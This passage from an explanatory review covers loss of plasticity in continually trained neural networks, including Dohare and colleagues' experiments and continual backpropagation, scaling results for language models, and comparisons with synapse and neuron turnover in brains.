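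When all the pictures were equally common in training, people got 85.7% right on new pictures, where only the rule helped, and 7.3% right when only memory helped. When a few pictures dominated training, they got 17.0% right on new pictures and 97.4% right from memory. Guessing would give about 10%. Small transformer networks switched between using the rule and using memory at about the same point as people. The task and the feedback stayed the same, so the mix of examples determined which strategy both people and transformers used. But people also benefited from seeing varied examples early in training, and the transformers did not.

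Training can also make what a model learns in context permanent. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) give a model an example solution in its context and use it as the teacher for a copy that doesn't see the example. The copy writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. They report that this taught models new tasks better than ordinary imitation did, with much less forgetting.

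In Joshi and colleagues' tests, carefully tuned imitation did about as well as self-distillation on science and tool use. But it did worse on questions from the American bar exam, gaining 23.3 points on the new task and losing 9.9 on old ones, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Self-distillation loosely resembles McClelland and colleagues' account of memory, in that what the model picks up quickly from its context gradually changes its weights. Unlike the hippocampus in that account, the context does not store the experience for later replay, so someone has to supply the example again each time.

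## Networks that stop being able to learn

All these ways of protecting old knowledge assume that the network can still learn the next task. But a network trained for long enough may lose this ability, which is called plasticity.

Researchers had noticed by about 2000 that small networks can lose the ability to learn. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed that modern networks have the problem too.

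### Two thousand pairs of pictures

The researchers used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its 1,000 categories make about half a million possible pairs. In each task, a network learned to tell one pair apart, such as cats and houses. It trained on 1,200 small photographs, going through the full set 250 times. The researchers then tested it on 200 new photographs and started training it on another pair. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a lasting fall in the scores meant the network had become worse at learning.

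On early tasks, the networks got up to 88% of the test photographs right. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network without hidden layers, or worse. This happened with every step size the researchers tried. With some step sizes, accuracy rose over the first tasks before it fell, so a shorter experiment would have made it look as if networks get better at learning with practice.

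The second test used CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. An 18-layer network started with five categories and received five more at a time, while still training on the old ones. Telling more categories apart is harder, so the researchers compared the network at every stage with one trained from scratch on the same categories. Earlier training improved accuracy at first but reduced it after 40 categories. With all 100, the continually trained network was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch.

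The third test was a simulated ant-like robot that earned reward for walking forwards efficiently. Every 2 million steps, the researchers changed the friction of the floor, so the ant had to adjust its walk. A standard reinforcement learning method did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, the ant improved for about 3 million steps but was failing every attempt by 20 million. Its data still changed in this case, because changes in how it walked gave it different experiences to learn from.

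### Dead units, large weights and lost variety

Only the network's weights differed between the first picture task and the 2,000th. The objective, learning rule, architecture and task difficulty stayed the same. The small random weights at the start must therefore have some property that makes a network good at learning, and training must destroy it. Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompanied the decline in learning.

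One was a growing number of dead units. Most of their networks used the function that turns negative sums into zero. Suppose a unit receives the brightness of two pixels, which is never negative, and training has made its weights −0.2 and −0.1. Its sum is never positive, so it outputs zero for every picture. A small change in either weight would leave the output at zero, so both slopes are zero and gradient descent cannot revive the unit. In a test with handwritten digits, the researchers shuffled the pixels in a new way for each task, and up to a quarter of the units were dead after 800 tasks.

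The weights also grew, which can slow learning by making the loss much steeper in some directions than in others. Suppose the loss is the squared error and a weight affects the output through a later connection of strength 10. Any step size above 0.01 then overshoots so far that the error grows. If the later connection had a strength of 1, the limit would be 1. But the whole network normally shares one step size, and keeping it below 0.01 means that each step removes less than 2% of the error in a weight that acts through a connection of strength 1.

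The units also became more alike. Dohare and colleagues measured this by the effective rank of a layer, roughly the number of units it would take to produce the layer's activity:

effective rank = exp(−sum of p × log p)

Here p is the share of each independent pattern in the layer's activity. Four patterns with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the effective rank is about 1.2. The layer still has all its units, but most of them add almost nothing, so the network starts the next task with few features to build on.

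Several popular training methods worsened the loss of plasticity. With Adam, a standard method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, about 60% of the units died in the test with shuffled digits. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also made networks lose more plasticity. But dead units, weight size and rank were about the same as without dropout, so they cannot fully explain the loss of plasticity.

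### Resetting the least useful units

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps giving the network a few fresh random units. After each ordinary training step, it updates a score for every hidden unit:

utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × size of unit's output × sum of sizes of its outgoing weights

A unit with an output of 0.1 and outgoing weights that add up to 0.5 contributes 0.05, while one with an output of 2 and weights that add up to 3 contributes 6. The score is a running average, so a brief drop in a unit's output does not by itself give it a low score.

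The program then does the following in each layer:

- It finds the units old enough to replace. In the CIFAR-100 test, a new unit was safe for its first 1,000 training steps.
- It adds a small fraction of their number to a counter. With 512 units and a fraction of 0.00001, the counter grows by about 0.005 per step and reaches 1 after roughly 200 steps.
- When the counter passes 1, it resets the unit with the lowest utility. The unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights become zero.

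A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it does not disturb what the network already does. Backpropagation can then raise these weights if the unit's output is useful, and once they are no longer zero, errors reach the incoming weights too. A new unit also has a utility of zero, so the program would immediately reset it again if it were not protected for a time.

The method removed the deficit on CIFAR-100 and gave the best results on the ImageNet pairs. With a small penalty on large weights, it also kept the ant improving for all 50 million steps on the constant floor. The reset rate amounts to roughly 5,400 replacements in a layer of 512 units over the whole CIFAR-100 experiment, though the program may have reset some units many times and others never.

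A penalty on large weights, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, also helped without any resets. With it, the ImageNet network kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. But the CIFAR-100 network already had such a penalty and lost plasticity anyway. In the ant, the penalty kept the weights so small that the agent could not commit to a good way of walking. Shrink and Perturb, which combines the penalty with small random changes to the weights, often worked better than the penalty alone.

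Resetting more of a network restores more plasticity but destroys more useful knowledge. *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses this tradeoff by replacing each table of weights, before new data arrive, with the closest one that scales all directions equally. For example, a layer that multiplies one input by 4 and another by 0.25 would afterwards multiply both by 1. The method did better than standard resets on image, text and control tasks, but the researchers assumed that the network could keep training on its old data, which would help it recover anything the reset had damaged.

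### Language models and a Vietnamese test

The networks in these experiments were small by today's standards. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same decline in language models with 5 to 314 million weights. (These figures leave out the table that turns tokens into numbers.)

They trained each model on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, then started again with new English text. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured its average loss during that training. They then discarded the copy, so the model itself never learned any Vietnamese.

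At first, most models got better at learning Vietnamese as they trained on more of the other languages. Every model eventually started to get worse, but larger models did so later. The models with 5 and 12 million weights got worse from the first cycle on, while the one with 83 million improved until the seventh.

The changes were small. The largest model's best result on Vietnamese was just over 1.5% better than its result after one cycle, and the 53-million-parameter model gained 0.5%. The choice of language just before the test mattered as much. The smallest model's average loss was 1.7% higher after Russian than after English, and such differences often hid the decline. To locate the turning points more precisely, the researchers averaged neighbouring results and added tests after Chinese and German, which affected the Vietnamese results in much the same way as Russian.

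They then fitted a formula to the turning points:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

P is the number of weights and T is the number of tasks before the decline begins, where a task is 5 billion tokens of one language.

| Weights (millions) | Measured turning point (tasks) | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 27 | 16 | 19 |
| 39 | 18 | 25 |
| 53 | 54 | 32 |
| 83 | 54 | 46 |
| 106 | 62 | 56 |
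| 314 | 118 | 138 |

For a billion weights, the formula gives

0.000013 × 1,000,000,000^0.8269 ≈ 360 tasks

or 1.8 trillion tokens. This is an extrapolation to a model three times as large as any they tested, from only eight points. The usual statistics for such a fit give a 95% range of roughly 110 to 1,200 tasks for a new model of that size, or about 0.5 to 6 trillion tokens.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that making models larger brings diminishing returns, because an exponent below 1 means the turning point grows more slowly than the model. Doubling the number of weights delays it by a factor of 1.77. But the exponent is less than two standard errors (0.10 each) below 1, so the data do not clearly rule out a turning point that grows in proportion to model size. The evidence that larger models decline later is much stronger.

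The turning point is where further training on other languages stops helping a model learn Vietnamese and starts to hurt. This is different from the point where the model becomes worse than a fresh one. A model just past the turning point may still learn Vietnamese better than it did after its first cycle.

### Training for too long

Evidence from a larger model seems to fit the extrapolation. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, after further training to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues report that the same study found no consistent harm in models with 7 billion weights after 2 trillion tokens, and their own formula puts the turning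 point for that size at about 9 trillion.

The agreement is encouraging, but the two studies may not have measured the same thing. Springer and colleagues attribute the harm to weights becoming more sensitive, so that any change to them disrupts the model more. This is almost the opposite of a dead unit, which gradient descent cannot change. A model could also score worse after fine-tuning because it lost old abilities, whereas the Vietnamese test measures only new learning.

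Settings chosen in pretraining can affect how well a model learns later. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

new weight = weight after gradient step − step size × λ × old weight

The usual value of λ is 0.1. After fine-tuning, the best models were pretrained with a λ of 1.0, or 0.3 for a model that had trained for much longer. In four of the five groups of models, the best λ for fine-tuning was higher than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss. A model could therefore predict text worse than another after pretraining and still perform better after fine-tuning. Pretraining loss measures what a network has learned so far, and networks with similar losses can differ in how well they learn new tasks.

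Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the standard weight decay of 0.1, so a stronger setting might have delayed the decline in their models. The decline also came very late for ordinary training. At 1.8 trillion tokens, a model with a billion weights would have been trained on 1,800 tokens per weight, 90 times the ratio of 20 that researchers often treat as the best use of computing power. Developers often train small models far past that ratio, so the problem is most likely to matter in practice for small models.

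### Whether sudden changes exaggerate the problem

Most of these experiments switch abruptly from one task to the next, but the world usually changes more gradually. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) gives the example of the word "sick", which has come to mean "cool" as well as "ill". People can learn the new meaning while the old one is still in use.

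To test whether the suddenness matters, the researchers trained a network to memorise random labels for pictures of digits, then repeatedly replaced the labels with new random ones. When the labels changed suddenly, the network's accuracy on the training pictures fell from 100% to the level of guessing within 50 sets of labels. In the gradual version, each picture's label moved in small steps, for example from "certainly 3" to "any digit is equally likely" and then to "certainly 7". Accuracy stayed close to 100% with 50 steps per change, while with two steps it still declined but was better than with a sudden switch. In another version, slowly replacing old examples with new ones preserved plasticity in small language networks too.

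Liu and Mou also offer a proof, in which the network starts at the bottom of a bowl in the loss. If the bowl moves only slightly, gradient descent can follow it, but after a sudden change the network may end up in a worse bowl. The proof assumes that each change only stretches or turns the loss a little, so a solution as good as the old one always remains nearby. The proof depends heavily on this assumption, which real changes may not satisfy. The experiments are better evidence, and they strongly suggest that sudden switches exaggerate the problem.

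These results do not show that gradual change removes the loss of plasticity. Liu and Mou saw a minor decline with the digits after the 35th task. Dohare and colleagues also tested a slowly changing problem, in which one bit of the input flipped at long intervals, and their networks' errors still rose over time, though those networks had only five hidden units.

To remove the switches, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained models with 5, 12 and 27 million weights on an unchanging mixture of all eight languages. Each model still eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The 27-million-weight model did worse than at its first test after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time. Abrupt switches therefore seem to hasten the decline but not to be necessary for it.

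This counters the claim that sudden switches in training cause all the loss of plasticity. It doesn't show what would happen if the new task arrived gradually, because the Vietnamese test was itself a sudden switch. A fairer test of Liu and Mou's view would mix in a little Vietnamese at first and slowly increase its share.

### What researchers agree on about causes

Researchers broadly agree that long training can leave a network's weights in a state from which gradient descent learns poorly, and that keeping weights small or adding randomness often helps. They disagree about which property of the weights causes the poor learning.

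Weight growth and inactive units, the usual explanations for lost plasticity, proved unreliable in the language models. In the 106-million model, the average weight shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles while performance on Vietnamese got worse. In the 53-million model, the weights grew while performance was still improving. More than 95% of the units in one layer of that model became nearly inactive, but the 12-million model, which lost the most plasticity of the models compared, showed no rise in inactive units after the fifth cycle.

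Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, prove that a network can score well on some of these measures and still be unable to learn a particular task. For example, a network might have ten possible inputs and output 0 for all of them. Eight inputs each activate a unit of their own and the other two activate none, so the effective rank is 8, which is high. If a new task requires different outputs for only those last two inputs, the only errors occur on inputs that activate no units, so every slope is zero and the network learns nothing.

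They also saved small networks at many points in training and used each measure to predict which of two saved versions would reduce its loss more on a new task. Guessing would be correct half the time. Predictions based on effective rank were correct about 70% of the time on a slowly changing problem and 86% on shuffled digits. Those based on the share of active units were correct about 67% of the time on the first problem but only 35 to 39% on the digits, where the version with more active units usually learned less.

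Wang and colleagues' own measure combines the steepness of the loss on the new task with how consistent the slope is from one batch of examples to the next. It was right about 98% of the time on the first problem and 90% on the second, which makes it a good warning signal. However, it is close to measuring the learning itself, and it does not explain how the network lost its ability to learn.

Dead units may not be the main cause, because reviving them does not reliably restore learning. In Liu and Mou's experiments, a method that resets inactive units helped moderately with images but did poorly with language. They cite earlier work suggesting that such resets suit transformers poorly, because the smooth activation functions in many transformers keep units from dying completely. Different networks may lose plasticity for different reasons, so a remedy that works in one may do little in another.

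### Parts that adult brains replace

Adult brains also replace some of their parts. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on tiny bumps called spines. Repeated microscope images of living adult mice show some spines disappearing and new ones growing over days and weeks, while many last for months. Learning a new skill makes more new spines grow, and some of those persist.

New neurons are much rarer. Adult rodents keep adding them to part of the hippocampus and to the brain region that processes smell, but add hardly any to the cortex. Researchers still disagree about whether adult humans form a meaningful number of new neurons in the hippocampus. In rodents, many of the new neurons die within weeks, and which ones survive depends partly on activity and learning. For a time, the new neurons are also more plastic than the older ones around them.

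The resemblance to continual backpropagation is well supported as a description. Both add new parts while keeping most of the old ones, and the new parts last if they become useful. Young hippocampal cells are a closer match than spines, because continual backpropagation resets whole units, whereas a spine is more like a single weight. But the new cells join a circuit instead of replacing its least useful cell, and they occur in only a few brain areas. Dohare and colleagues compare their method to trial and error in evolution and behaviour.

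Spine turnover may be why brains stay able to learn, but this is only a suggestion. Spines could come and go for other reasons, such as upkeep, and existing synapses can change strength without being replaced. The adult human cortex keeps learning with almost no new neurons, so resetting whole units cannot be the only way to preserve plasticity.

People generally learn new skills and associations more slowly as they get older, and some researchers have compared this with the decline in networks. In 2000, Ellis and Lambon Ralph used simulated networks to argue that adults process words learned early in life more easily because a maturing system loses plasticity. But a network's decline must come from training, because its weights do not wear out. Older people have learned more and their bodies have also aged, with changes in blood supply, hearing and sight, so their slower learning may not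 come from experience alone.

Experiments that vary experience without much ageing give different results. In the 1940s, Harry Harlow gave monkeys hundreds of problems in which one of two objects hid food. The task resembles a sequence of ImageNet pairs, but the monkeys learned later problems far faster than early ones. They seem to have learned a strategy that worked for every pair, which was to stay with an object that had food under it and otherwise switch. The monkeys might have declined after thousands of problems, since some of Dohare and colleagues' networks also improved over their first tasks, but nothing in Harlow's results suggested this.
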